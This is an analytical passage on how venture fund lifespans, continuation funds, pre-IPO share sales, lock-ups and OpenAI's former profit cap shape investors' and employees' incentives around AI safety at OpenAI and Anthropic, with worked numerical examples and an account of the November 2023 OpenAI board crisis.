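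*Dragoneer以OpenAI股权为饵募集10亿延续基金* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, still described the deal as under way on September 1, and there seems to have been no public announcement of its completion since. Coller, now Coller EQT, has continued to invest in continuation funds. *Blackstone, Coller EQT lead €1.1bn DevCo continuation fund for quantum computing specialist* (Didymus, 2026) names it as a lead backer of a fund that will hold a single company, Bluefors. Anthropic's November listing valued the company about 55% above its May round. If Lightspeed's new fund did buy Anthropic shares near the May price, its investors already have a large gain on paper.

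### What two years of delay cost

Fund investors look at the multiple, but they also look at the annual return, which depends on how long the money was tied up. For a 10x return after n years, it is

annual return = 10^(1/n) − 1

The last column below shows what the same 10x return is worth today, per dollar invested, to an investor who could earn 20% a year elsewhere.

| Years until the sale | Annual return | Value today |
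|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | $4.02 |
| 5¼ | 55% | $3.84 |
| 6 | 47% | $3.35 |
| 7 | 39% | $2.79 |
| 10 | 26% | $1.62 |

If safety work delays the sale from year five to year seven, the annual return falls from 58% to 39%, even though the company sells for the same price. The delay reduces the investment's value by 31%, and the final price would have to be 44% higher to make up for it. A three-month delay would require a price only 5% higher.

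Annual returns can also exaggerate the cost of waiting. Notable's 15x gain on Anthropic took about 20 months, which is roughly 400% a year. Six more months would have cut that to about 250%, yet an investor who could earn 20% a year elsewhere would have needed a price only 10% higher to make up for the wait. A manager who advertises annual returns to raise the next fund may therefore resist a delay more than the investors' financial interests justify. Abuzov and colleagues found that continuation funds have reported higher annual returns but lower multiples than comparable funds, though most continuation funds still hold their companies.

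The manager's share of profits depends mainly on the size of the gain rather than its speed. Speed matters more when a fund has a hurdle, a minimum annual return that investors must receive before the manager takes a share. In most private equity funds the hurdle is 8% a year. If a fund invests $100 million at the start, investors must receive $216 million after ten years or $252 million after twelve. A fund that ends with $230 million would earn its manager a share after ten years but not after twelve.

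A delay can be far more expensive if it runs past the fund's ten-year limit. A fund in its eighth year might hold a company that is due to list in the ninth. A two-year delay moves the listing to year eleven. If the fund's investors won't grant an extension, the manager has to sell the shares unlisted, perhaps at a steep discount. According to CFi.CN, the average price in second-hand deals in the first half of 2026 was 65% to 70% of the holdings' stated value. At that price, the fund would lose about a third of the shares' stated value.

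So the deadline gives an old fund a strong motive to oppose a delay that pushes a listing past the fund's final year, but few safety decisions would cause such a delay. An AI developer can hold back a model for three months and still list on schedule, provided that its rivals don't take too many customers. The largest AI companies have also grown too quickly for the ten-year limit to matter much. Anthropic listed about three years after Menlo and Sound first invested. Pressure to show growth before the next financing round, usually a year or two away, probably affects a company like that much more.

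### What funds do as they age

In *Start-up funding inefficiencies due to VC's Limited horizon* (2005), Kandel, Leshchinskii and Yuklea model a manager who must dispose of every company when the fund ends. Midway through, the manager privately learns whether each company is good and how long it is likely to need. The best policy would be to close the bad companies at once and support the good ones, however slow. The manager departs from this policy because buyers at the end of the fund can't tell a bad company from a good one that is running late.

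Suppose, for illustration, that a finished good company is worth $100 million and a bad one nothing. If half of the unfinished companies on offer are good, buyers who can't tell them apart will pay $50 million for any of them. A manager who spends another $20 million of the fund's money on a bad company can sell it for $50 million. The fund gains $30 million, and the manager keeps 20% of that, or $6 million. Closing the company would have earned the manager nothing, so the manager keeps it going and wastes the $20 million.

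A manager may instead neglect a good but slow company. It will also sell for $50 million unfinished, whether or not the manager keeps helping it, because buyers can't see the help. If the help creates a 10% chance of finishing in time and selling for $100 million, it adds $5 million to the fund on average and $1 million to the manager's share. A manager with better uses for the time will stop helping, even if the company would eventually have been worth $100 million with support.

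Under assumptions they consider reasonable, Kandel and colleagues estimate the loss at 10% to 25% of the value the fund could have created. In the journal version, *VC funds* (2010), they add what they call illustrative evidence that the effect is significant. The remedies they propose include giving the manager a smaller share in unfinished companies, a right to part of the later profits, and joint investment with a younger fund. Under this model, the frontier AI companies to watch would be struggling developers in old funds. The danger there is different from haste, because investors have a reason to keep these companies going and to present them as nearly finished.

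Barrot (2014), *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, used data on 3,435 venture funds that invested between 1980 and 2010 to examine how funds' choice of companies changes as the funds age. Compared with funds in their first three years, older funds chose companies that were 3.5 years older and had completed half a financing round more on average. They were also less likely to back companies at the earliest stage. The pattern held when Barrot followed the same fund over time, so it can't be explained solely by differences between the managers of older and younger funds. Corporate funds and evergreen funds, which have no fixed end, did not show this pattern, which is good evidence that the deadline matters, rather than a fund's age itself.

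The drift was weaker in hot markets, when companies reach an exit faster, so it may be weak for AI companies in 2026. The drift was stronger among experienced firms, which often run several funds at once and can put a young company into a young fund. In the published version (2017), Barrot also reports that managers whose funds did well early went on to choose less innovative companies, as one would expect if they were protecting their carried interest.

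A fund with little time left therefore tends to buy something safer. This weakens the argument that the deadline encourages venture capitalists to gamble. But a manager who is behind may react differently. Barrot cites research by Ljungqvist, Richardson and Wolfenzon that found some buyout funds took riskier deals late in their lives, especially after poor early results. Those managers had little profit to protect and little time left to earn any.

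A short horizon also affects which industries investors fund. The economist Josh Lerner wants to "break the tyranny" of the ten-year cycle, according to *Long-term investors can help break VC's short-term trap* (2025). He counts more than 3,500 American start-ups a year receiving a first round of funding in software and in business and consumer products, against 1,500 or fewer in fields such as drugs, medical devices and hardware. He blames low returns and regulation as well as fund life. His example of a project poorly suited to the ten-year cycle is a chip factory, which costs billions before anyone knows whether it works. Training a frontier AI model is more like building a chip factory than developing ordinary software, yet investors have been eager to pay for it. The ten-year limit evidently does not deter them when revenue and valuations rise fast enough.

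A fund's age also affects how its investments turn out. *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds*, a Bank of Israel study by Haran Rosen, Montag and colleagues (2025), covers 1,043 first investments in very young Israeli start-ups, each with a single venture investor. It compares investments that the same fund made at different ages. Each extra year of fund age lowered the chance of a listing or acquisition by up to 5 percentage points, from an average of 23.5%.

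Older funds gave start-ups less support. With each additional year of a fund's age, a start-up received 27% fewer follow-on investments from it, and the chance that the investor had someone on the start-up's board fell by about 7 points from an average of 73%. Founders who had started companies before were also less likely to have an older fund as an investor, probably because they could choose and preferred a fund with more time left. The 5-point figure therefore reflects both which founders choose young funds and what old funds do.

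Barrot found a slightly higher chance of success for investments that experienced firms made late in a fund's life, which seems to contradict the Israeli study. But Barrot's older funds could improve their odds by buying mature companies, while the Israeli study covered only start-ups at the same early stage. A very young company gets less money and attention from a fund that is about to close. The Israeli data can't show whether that makes the company bolder or more careful.

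### Patient investors in China

These studies compare funds by age, which can be correlated with other factors, such as which founders approach a fund. *The Impact of Patient Capital* (Li, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses a cleaner test based on a rule change. In December 2014, China's insurance regulator allowed insurers to put up to 2% of their assets into venture funds. Insurers can wait a long time for their money, and in Chinese ownership records they were much less likely than individuals or companies to sell a stake in a fund early.

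The rule applied only to funds that raised money in yuan. Many of their managers also ran dollar funds, which raised money abroad and invested in the same kinds of Chinese start-up. Li and colleagues compared how a manager's yuan and dollar funds changed after the reform, using data on more than 7,000 funds raised from 2005 to 2019. The table uses the later figures they presented in July 2026.

| | Yuan funds before the reform | Change relative to dollar funds |
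|---|---|---|
| Average time a fund held a company | 5.1 years | +0.7 years |
| Exits more than five years after investing | 41% | +14 points |
| Age of company when the fund invested | 6.8 years | −1.2 years |
| Share of early-stage investments | 54% | +10.5 points |
| Companies listed or acquired | 15% | +8 points |

Patient money led managers to wait longer and to back younger companies, whose prospects are more uncertain. More of those companies also succeeded. They also appeared to produce more patents, but that result disappeared when Li and colleagues looked only at funds that predated the reform.

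The effects are surprisingly large for the amount of new money. Insurers' share of the capital rose by only about 3 points, and the chance that a yuan fund had any insurer among its investors rose by 17 points. If only those funds had changed their behaviour, each would have had to hold its companies about four years longer to produce the average in the table. Managers may have lengthened other funds in the hope of attracting insurers. Individuals' share also fell by about 10 points, so losing impatient investors may have mattered more than gaining patient ones. Or something else may have changed for yuan funds at the same time, though the main result held when Li and colleagues tested several candidates, including fund size and stock market conditions.

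They also ran an experiment with 116 managers. Each manager saw four imaginary funds with randomly chosen mixes of investors and decided how long each fund should last. Managers chose an average life of 9 years, and added 0.22 years for every extra year they thought the investors could wait. This estimate is only marginally significant in the strictest version of the analysis, but it is in the same direction as the reform's effect. When asked for their reasons, 86% of managers cited the investors' patience.

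Powerful managers responded least to the reform, after which holding periods rose by more than a year at smaller firms but by only 0.1 to 0.3 years at large ones. A pension fund that wanted a more patient manager would probably have less success with Lightspeed than with a newcomer. Li and colleagues also report that investors' patience has less effect when they can easily sell their stakes in a fund, perhaps because the manager has less need to suit people who can leave.

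### How firm is the deadline?

Fund contracts usually allow one to three extra years, but many funds take far more. More than a quarter of the venture funds raised in 2004 still held investments twenty years later, according to figures that Abuzov and colleagues cite. Across private equity, funds still held about 20 cents in unsold companies after ten years for each dollar invested in 1994, compared with 68 cents for each dollar invested in 2014.

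Some of those leftovers are worth little, but a firm can also keep its best company for decades. Dina (2026), in *Founders Fund's SpaceX stake is now worth over $50bn*, reports that Founders Fund invested about $600 million in SpaceX over nearly twenty years, presumably through a succession of funds. At the 2026 listing price, the stake was worth more than 80 times that amount. If all the money had gone in at the start, the return would be about 25% a year. Few fund investors would complain about that, though it is less than half the annual return on a 10x gain in five years.

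Continuation funds have made it easier for managers to keep investments longer. Managers raised five of these funds in 2018 and more than 130 in 2024, when the new funds totalled over $80 billion. Dragoneer, another investor in OpenAI, recently raised $1 billion for one, half its target. CFi.CN reports that Dragoneer included OpenAI and SpaceX shares to attract buyers, but mainly wanted to keep its stakes in other companies, including an insurance wholesaler. Buyers paid 5% to 20% less than the stated value for some holdings and full value for others.

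Managers can't always use a continuation fund. The company may have to consent, and Axios' *Pro Rata* quotes Anthropic's warning, issued while it was still private, that any transfer of its stock without its board's approval was void. Fund investors can object too. In Abuzov and colleagues' model, they block managers who are so far behind that delay is their only hope of earning carried interest. Consistent with the model, better-performing funds are more likely to set up continuation funds, so a manager who is losing is unlikely to get more time for a risky bet this way.

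Open-ended, or evergreen, funds have no end date. *Adams Street expands evergreen platform into VC with Luxembourg fund launch* (Didymus, 2026) describes a new one for wealthy individuals outside the United States. It is "semi-liquid", which normally means that investors can ask for some of their money back at regular intervals. The manager escapes the ten-year limit but may have to find cash whenever nervous investors want it. Barrot's evergreen funds, by contrast, reinvested the proceeds of each sale. Individuals were also the least patient investors in the Chinese data, and Li and colleagues warn that opening American private funds to the public could erode patience. An evergreen fund could therefore have a shorter horizon than the ten-year fund it replaces.

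### What a longer-lived owner would care about

In theory, a fund that is about to sell its shares still has a financial reason to prevent harm after the sale, provided the buyer can see the danger and will pay less because of it. Suppose a company would be worth $100 billion without a flaw that has a 10% chance of destroying it two years after the fund sells. A fund with 2% of the shares would receive $1.8 billion from a buyer who knew about the flaw and $2 billion from one who did not. The fund therefore loses $200 million, and has a reason to want the flaw fixed before the sale, only if the buyer knows about it. A fund that kept its shares for another five years would face an expected loss of $200 million either way.

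Longer fund lives could therefore make investors more careful about dangers that are both slow and hidden. Some dangers may well be both, because AI developers know much more about their models than outsiders do. Longer lives should make less difference for a disaster in the next few years, because the funds would probably still own shares under either arrangement. A ten-year fund that started in 2023, for example, runs until 2033. The longer-lived fund would also still count only its own $200 million, however much damage the flaw did to other people.

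Continuation funds change who bears that loss. Managers usually put most or all of their carried interest from the sale into the new fund, and the typical manager's stake doubles from 3% to 6%. That gives the manager more to lose from later harm. But most of the pension funds cash out. Funds of funds, wealth managers and similar intermediaries make up 14% of investors in the old funds and two-thirds of the new investors. The new investors may therefore have less reason than pension funds to worry about damage to the whole economy, though pension money also finances many of them.

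The new investors don't seem to be planning to hold their stakes for long. According to a report by the bank PJT Partners, cited by CFi.CN, buyers of second-hand stakes now favour holdings they expect to turn into cash in 2027 or 2028. Lightspeed's plan to add Anthropic when the AI company's valuation had more than doubled in three months also looks more like a bet on a rising price than a wish to oversee the company for another decade.

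The studies of investor horizon measured how old the companies were, how long funds held them and how often they succeeded, but none measured harm to anyone outside the companies. An AI developer with patient investors could spend two extra years testing a model before selling it, or building a more powerful one without having to earn revenue. Both would appear in data like Li and colleagues' as a longer holding period.

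## Share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic before a stock market listing

A patient fund can wait ten years for its money, but employees paid partly in shares may want cash sooner, for example to buy a house. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore organised sales that let staff and some early investors sell shares while the companies were still private. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that these sales paid out about $14 billion over the five years to June 2026. Critics can see a danger in these sales, because people who have already sold shares lose less if the company later causes a disaster.

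### How a tender offer works

In a tender offer, a buyer names a price per share and the total it will spend. The company decides who may sell and how much, and holders typically have a few weeks to accept. If they offer more shares than that total covers, the buyer usually takes the same proportion from each. For example, if a buyer has $1 billion to spend and staff offer $1.5 billion of shares, everyone sells two-thirds of what they offered. In a buyback, the company buys the shares with its own cash.

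Companies hold tenders mainly to keep their staff. Employees may owe tax on shares before they can sell any, and those with stock options have to buy the shares first. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91. At that average price, an employee with 100,000 options would need $291,000 to buy the shares, and perhaps much more for the tax, before receiving any money from them. Javier Avalos, who runs the data firm Caplight, told The Information that companies feel a lot of pressure to let staff sell shares they have held for a while.

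A tender offer lets the company control when shares are sold and keep out unwanted buyers. It reduces the pressure to go public but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI and Anthropic both need enormous sums for computing power and a tender offer raises no money for them.

### The sales at each company

OpenAI completed at least eight sales in the five years, which paid its employees over $9 billion. In one of them, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, with a limit of $30 million each, according to The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The average seller received at most $11 million. The total was almost four times the $1.7 billion that staff at all the private companies in Carta's data sold in 2025. In June 2026, while filing draft papers for a listing, OpenAI began planning another sale at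 a valuation of $730 billion, its value in the March financing round excluding the new money.

Anthropic held its first share sale, a buyback, in May 2025. Investors had just valued the company at $58 billion before new money, in the round in which Notable bought its shares. If the buyback used that price, an employee who sold $1 million of shares gave up about $15 million by the time of the listing, judging by Notable's gain.

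Anthropic arranged another share sale in early 2026. Dataconomy, citing Bloomberg, reported a planned size of $5 billion to $6 billion, with the company valued at $350 billion, the same as in its February round before the new money. The final amount may have been smaller. If The Information's estimates are right, OpenAI's employees account for over $9 billion of the $14 billion total, leaving less than $5 billion for early investors and everyone at Anthropic.

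### Who could sell when Anthropic listed

After a listing, lock-up agreements usually stop existing shareholders from selling for some months, so that heavy selling does not depress the price. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the offering itself and was considering longer lock-ups than usual.

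Existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering, according to Anthropic (2026). The seven co-founders sold all of these, each receiving about $280 million for 3.4 million shares, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026) reported from the final prospectus. No venture fund sold shares. The founders have said they intend to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity, but they are not bound to do so.

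Staff could sell on the market for the first time that same day. Dina (2026) reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that they could sell 10% of their shares. The table combines the terms in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

| When | Shares that become free to sell | Main terms |
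|---|---|---|
| First trading day, November 19 | Up to 315 million | 10% of the locked-up shares of staff, former staff, consultants, and officers and directors who are not founders |
| December 15 and January 5 | 303 million on each date | Larger holders can start selling, with 1.8% of their shares on the first date |
| January 19 and February 2 | 353 million on each date | Further releases |
| Just after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | Includes another 35% of employees' shares |
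| About 180 days after listing | Around 70 million per founder | 29% of each founder's shares |

More shares can be sold after each later earnings report, over about a year. The lock-ups cover roughly 15.5 billion shares, nearly every share Anthropic did not sell in the offering. This count includes shares that staff and lenders have a right to but do not yet own.

It is unclear how much the staff sold on the first day. The summary of an article by Dina put it at $25 billion, but all 315 million shares would have been worth only $26 billion at the offering price, so the figure looks more like the most they could have sold than what they actually sold. MarketWatch points out that the day's trading volume does not show who was selling. Directors and senior officers have to report their trades, and none had reported a sale on the market by November 26. One director had bought 60,240 shares at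 the offering price.

### What early cash does to a founder's choice

Broughman and Wansley treat early cash as part of a founder's compensation for accepting risk. In their model, an investor's promise to buy $2 million of the founder's shares if early news is good lowers the cost of bearing the risk by about $2.5 million.

Broughman and Wansley use this result to explain why a founder would sign the deal. The same promise can also change which plan the founder chooses. In the version of the model where everyone holds common stock, the founder preferred the safe plan, by 4.35 to 4.22. Add the promise of a $2 million sale after good news. Under the risky plan, the founder's shares are then worth an average of $65 million, so $2 million buys about 3% of them. The founder ends up with $2 million instead of nothing if the later news is bad, and $128 million instead of $130 million if it is good:

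safe plan: ¼ × (√5.5 + √11.5 + √16.9 + √58.1) = 4.37

risky plan: ¼ × (√0 + √30 + √2 + √128) = 4.55

The founder now picks the risky plan. The sale hardly affects the safe plan, which already paid a decent sum in every outcome. (As before, these figures leave out the early investor's share. Including it would widen the gap, because the same $2 million would be a larger part of the founder's wealth.)

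The effect is much weaker for people as rich as Anthropic's founders, who each still own shares worth about $20 billion at the offering price. A founder with the model's attitude to risk and no other wealth would bet those shares on a 50% chance of winning only if the prize were at least $80 billion. With $280 million in cash, the founder would need $72 billion. The cash makes the founder somewhat more willing to take risks, but not enough to accept a 50% chance of doubling the money. Early cash probably matters more at a young company, where it can leave someone with a house instead of nothing if the company fails.

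### Selling before the disaster

Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that makes its shares worthless. The chance that this happens within n years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That risk comes to 3.0% over three years and 18.2% over twenty. A shareholder who sells after three years therefore avoids more than four-fifths of the risk that a twenty-year shareholder faces. Critics argue that if shareholders can sell that early, they have little reason to pay for precautions whose benefits come later.

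The assumption of a steady 1% is a simplification. An early seller avoids even more of the danger if it grows as AI systems become more capable, but less if a new technology is most dangerous in its first years.

The argument also assumes that people sell most of what they own. OpenAI's limit of $30 million would have let many employees sell all their shares, but those with the largest holdings could have sold only a small part. Novaknown calculates that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sold about 1.4% of his shares in the offering, so a later fall in their value would still affect nearly all of his original holding. He and the other founders could sell far more from May 2027.

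Founders who sell shares before a listing do not necessarily lose control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a company the founders own holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, though not on the election of the directors whom a separate trust chooses. The special share has no claim on profits, and its votes do not depend on how many ordinary shares the founders own. The founders could therefore, in principle, considerably reduce their financial stake in Anthropic and keep those votes.

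### When the buyer sees the danger

The best reply to the timing argument is that a buyer who knows about the danger pays less, so the seller bears the loss through the price. The same reply applied to a fund selling shares in a flawed company.

Take a share that will be worth $100 in twenty years if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one, and ignore interest. A buyer who understands the danger after three years sees seventeen more years of it and pays

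100 × 0.99¹⁷ = $84.29

At the start, the holder has a 97% chance of reaching that sale, so the share is worth $81.79 on average, the same as if the holder kept it for all twenty years. The table shows both values and what the holder would gain from a precaution that halved the yearly risk from the start.

| What the holder does | Average value at 1% a year | Average value at 0.5% a year | Gain from the precaution |
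|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the share for twenty years | $81.79 | $90.46 | $8.67 |
| Sells after three years to a buyer who sees the danger | $81.79 | $90.46 | $8.67 |
| Sells after three years to a buyer who overlooks it | $97.03 | $98.51 | $1.48 |

An early seller has as much reason to pay for the precaution as an owner who stays for twenty years, provided the buyer understands the danger. If the buyer overlooks it, the seller's reason to pay falls by five-sixths, because the buyer pays $100 for a share worth $84 on average and unknowingly takes on the $16 loss. The seller's reason to pay may also fall with an informed buyer who plans to resell the share to someone less careful, since that buyer would also be willing to pay close to $100.

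Selling shares early does not in itself put a new loss on outsiders. Suppose the catastrophe would also cost the public $1,000 for each share. Over the last seventeen years, that is an average loss of $157 per share, which the public bears whoever owns the share. The share price would reflect that $157 only if the law made the company or its shareholders pay and they had the money. Limited liability and gaps in the law keep it out of the price. An early sale makes outsiders worse off only when it leads an owner to skip a precaution that would also have protected them.

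The reply also fails for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because a government bond would then be as worthless as a share in the company that caused it. An investor choosing between the two has no financial reason to pay less for the share because of that risk, however well they understand it. The share price can therefore reflect the chance of a scandal, a lawsuit or a ruinous accident, but it is a poor guide to the chance of human extinction.

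### Do buyers see it?

Buyers of a company's shares differ in how much they know about it. In a buyback like Anthropic's in 2025, the buyer is the company itself, which knows more about its own dangers than most of the sellers do. If it overpays, the remaining shareholders bear the cost. A large investor in a tender can ask questions and refuse to buy. Members of the public who buy after a listing mostly depend on the prospectus and the press.

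In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic's first public filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz also concluded that the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so as to sound as normal as possible to investors. This is one reader's judgment, and Anthropic's warnings about AI are public. At least one analyst listed the end of humanity among the risks, according to Dina.

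The share price cannot settle the question, because it moves so much on ordinary news that it would hide any reaction to a small change in the chance of a catastrophe. In the example, halving the yearly risk would raise what an informed buyer pays after three years by 9%. Anthropic's shares fell by almost that much on their second day of trading, and within four trading sessions they had closed at $81.91, 27% below their opening price of $111.50.

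### Staff with money and funds that stayed

Letting employees sell shares early may also make a company safer. Employees whose savings are all in shares they cannot sell risk a great deal by criticising the company or resigning in protest. After a sale, they can afford to do either. Cameron cites estimates that the listing made nearly all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees millionaires on paper, with up to 2,800 holding more than $10 million and about 600 early employees holding more than $100 million. Someone with $10 million in shares could have sold $1 million worth on the first day, enough to live on for several years without a salary.

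A share sale that has been announced but not completed ties staff more closely to the company, because a crisis could cancel it. OpenAI had a tender offer for employee shares pending when its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, so employees had money at stake in how the dispute ended.

Selling shares also makes it easier for employees to tolerate a reckless plan, because someone who has sold half of their shares would lose only half as much if an accident ruined the company. The employees who can now afford to resign and do so may be the most cautious ones, which could leave bolder colleagues in charge of the next model. It is hard to say whether share sales make the companies more or less cautious overall, because employees' behavior is much harder to estimate than their finances.

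No venture fund sold shares in Anthropic's offering, and several planned to buy more, which at first seems inconsistent with investors rushing to leave before a disaster. The Information ran an article about them titled *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. The planned purchases are good evidence that these firms expected the shares to rise. Keeping their existing shares is much weaker evidence, because the lock-up required it. A fund with $25 billion of Anthropic stock can sell only about $450 million of it at the offering price on December 15.

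Early investors also received some of the money in the earlier tenders, though the totals do not separate their share from that of employees. Menlo's Matt Murphy told CNBC that the firm's job was "to get dollars back into foundations and endowments". Menlo can do this only by selling its shares or handing them over to those investors. If it does so as its lock-up ends over the next year, it will have owned its first Anthropic shares for about four years. If the risk of catastrophe were a steady 1% a year, Menlo would have been exposed to a total risk of about 4%.

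## What investors could require of OpenAI and Anthropic

Investors' shares in OpenAI and Anthropic are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but both companies set unusual terms for investment. OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn, and Anthropic limited what they could decide. If investors could still get these companies to do what they wanted, that would be strong evidence for the charge's second claim, that investors can pass their preference for risk on to a company.

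### A ceiling of 100 times the investment

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, which could accept donations but had no shares to sell. In March 2019, expecting to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, it created a profit-seeking partnership under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) announced that first-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that the nonprofit would own everything above that. According to Fortune, the first backers included the venture firm Khosla Ventures, and Microsoft invested a few months later.

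OpenAI presented the cap as a way to raise money while ensuring that most of the value the company created would benefit everyone, not as a way to make investors more cautious. Investors also signed papers accepting that OpenAI's duty to its charter came before their returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could have a financial stake in the partnership, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

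TechCrunch pointed out at the time that an investor who put in $10 million would not reach the cap until the investment produced $1 billion. Later investors negotiated their own limits. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Sam Altman described the caps as "single digits" by 2021.

### When a cap changes an investor's mind

A cap on returns can change which plan an investor prefers only if the plans differ in their returns above the cap. Suppose one plan has an even chance of returning 40x or nothing, and another has a one-in-ten chance of returning 300x and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the first plan returns 20x on average and the second 30x. With a cap of 100x, the second plan's average falls to 10x, so the investor prefers the first.

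The cap does much less to make investors accept a precaution when that precaution makes a large win less likely. Suppose the earlier start-up, with its 3% chance of success, would return 1,000x instead of 100x. A delay for testing that cuts the chance to 2.7% costs an investor without a cap an expected $3 per dollar invested, and saves about 30 cents by preventing a ruinous accident. With the cap, the delay costs 30 cents and saves 3 cents, so the investor has less at stake but still opposes it.

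A cap most affects investors who are already close to it. The table shows how an investor would respond to an even chance of doubling or halving the company's value. This gamble raises the company's value by 25% on average.

| Stake before the gamble, ignoring the cap | Average afterwards without a cap | Average afterwards with a 100x cap | Choice with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 12.5x | 12.5x | Accept |
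| 60x | 75x | 65x | Accept |
| 80x | 100x | 70x | Refuse |
| 100x | 125x | 75x | Refuse |
| 400x | 500x | 100x | Indifferent |

The capped investor refuses the gamble when the stake is worth between about 67x and 200x the original investment. Above 200x, the investor collects the full 100x even if the company loses half its value, and so has no financial reason to care about that loss.

The cap probably had little effect on what OpenAI's first investors wanted when they bought in, because only about one investment in 380 exceeds 100x in the power-law model of venture returns. But OpenAI turned out to be one of the exceptions. If an investor had bought in at a valuation of $3 billion and later rounds had halved their share of the company, the stake would have reached about 83x at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in October 2025, and 142x at the $852 billion valuation of March 2026. At both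 multiples, the cap would have given the investor a reason to favor caution. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, just as it might have begun to affect what investors wanted.

OpenAI may have planned to loosen the cap anyway. Press reports from 2023 described a rule that would raise it by 20% a year from 2025, so a 100x cap would have become about 620x after ten years. An investor whose returns had reached the cap could have earned 20% a year by waiting, which is a good return for a venture fund and requires no gamble.

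The cap also made the nonprofit's share of the profits work like a call option on OpenAI, since it was worth something only if the company grew large enough to pay every investor's cap. The nonprofit was responsible for restraining OpenAI, but it held the claim that gained most from risk-taking. Its directors would not have received the money themselves, so their incentive was weaker than a fund manager's carried interest. But a director who hoped to spend the profits above the caps on the public good had a reason to want those profits to be enormous.

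### The five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors did not need anyone's permission, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back within five days and that most of the directors who had removed him then left.

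On November 20 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them, according to Fortune (2026). In an open letter, the employees demanded the board's resignation and said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the directors, but the investors would have had a weak case because they had signed papers that put the mission first.

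The directors could legally have refused to reinstate Sam Altman. The New York Times reported that one of them, Helen Toner, told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have gone on building similar systems there, outside the nonprofit's control. The power to dismiss the chief executive therefore gave the board much less control than it appeared to.

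The role of the pending share sale is harder to establish. The venture firm Thrive Capital was due to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis put the sale in doubt, though it went ahead after Altman returned. Employees who expected to sell had an obvious reason to want him back, but in their letter employees criticized the board's conduct and competence and made no demand about the sale.

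The sale alone cannot explain why almost everyone signed. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so roughly half of its November staff had joined within the year and probably had few shares to sell. They still stood to lose future gains if the company collapsed. Loyalty to Altman and colleagues would also have led people to sign, and the letter does not show how many signed for each reason.

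Microsoft's job offers probably mattered more than the sale did, because they made the threat to leave believable. Employees who loved OpenAI or wanted to sell shares might have hesitated to resign without another job, but resigning was much less risky with a job waiting at Microsoft and colleagues going there too. The offers also weakened the financial motive for saving OpenAI, to the extent that Microsoft would have replaced the lost shares.

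It is less clear that investors overruled a decision about safety. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, but an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust instead, according to Stokel-Walker. The claim that investors wanted faster development is an inference from their push to bring back a chief executive under whom the company had grown quickly. Microsoft was also an unusual investor because it supplied OpenAI's computing power, sold products based on its models and could employ its whole staff, none of which an ordinary venture fund could do.

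By contrast, Jesse Fried, the legal scholar whose expert report supported the shareholders of Good Technology, considers such structures a mistake because they give lasting power to directors who have no stake in the business and whom its owners cannot easily remove. Fried's example is the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which could damage its parent company, Unilever, without bearing any of the cost. The objection is reasonable from an investor's point of view, but in a company that might cause a catastrophe, a board willing to act against the owners' financial interests could also protect people whose losses the owners ignore.

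### Money with a deadline

Investors bargained harder over the next two years. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation in a round led by Thrive. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a conventional for-profit structure within two years. According to Fortune (2024), some of the technology companies in the talks probably cared more about access to OpenAI's products than about a quick profit.

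OpenAI, in turn, reportedly asked investors in that round not to fund several rivals, including Anthropic. A company can ask for that only when many investors want its shares. Even so, at least 95 investors now own shares in both companies.

In the spring of 2025, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank set a tighter deadline. It agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but announced that the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The investors wanted shares with no ceiling on their value. This is the clearest documented case of investors using money to change a decision at a frontier AI company. None of the reported conditions required OpenAI to release a model sooner or spend less on safety.

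Investors got only part of what the original plan would have given them. OpenAI had intended to free the business from the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SoftBank stayed in the deal. OpenAI completed the revised restructuring in October 2025, two months before the deadline. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public mission against shareholders' financial interests. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and Microsoft's stake was 27% of the company. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received 26%.

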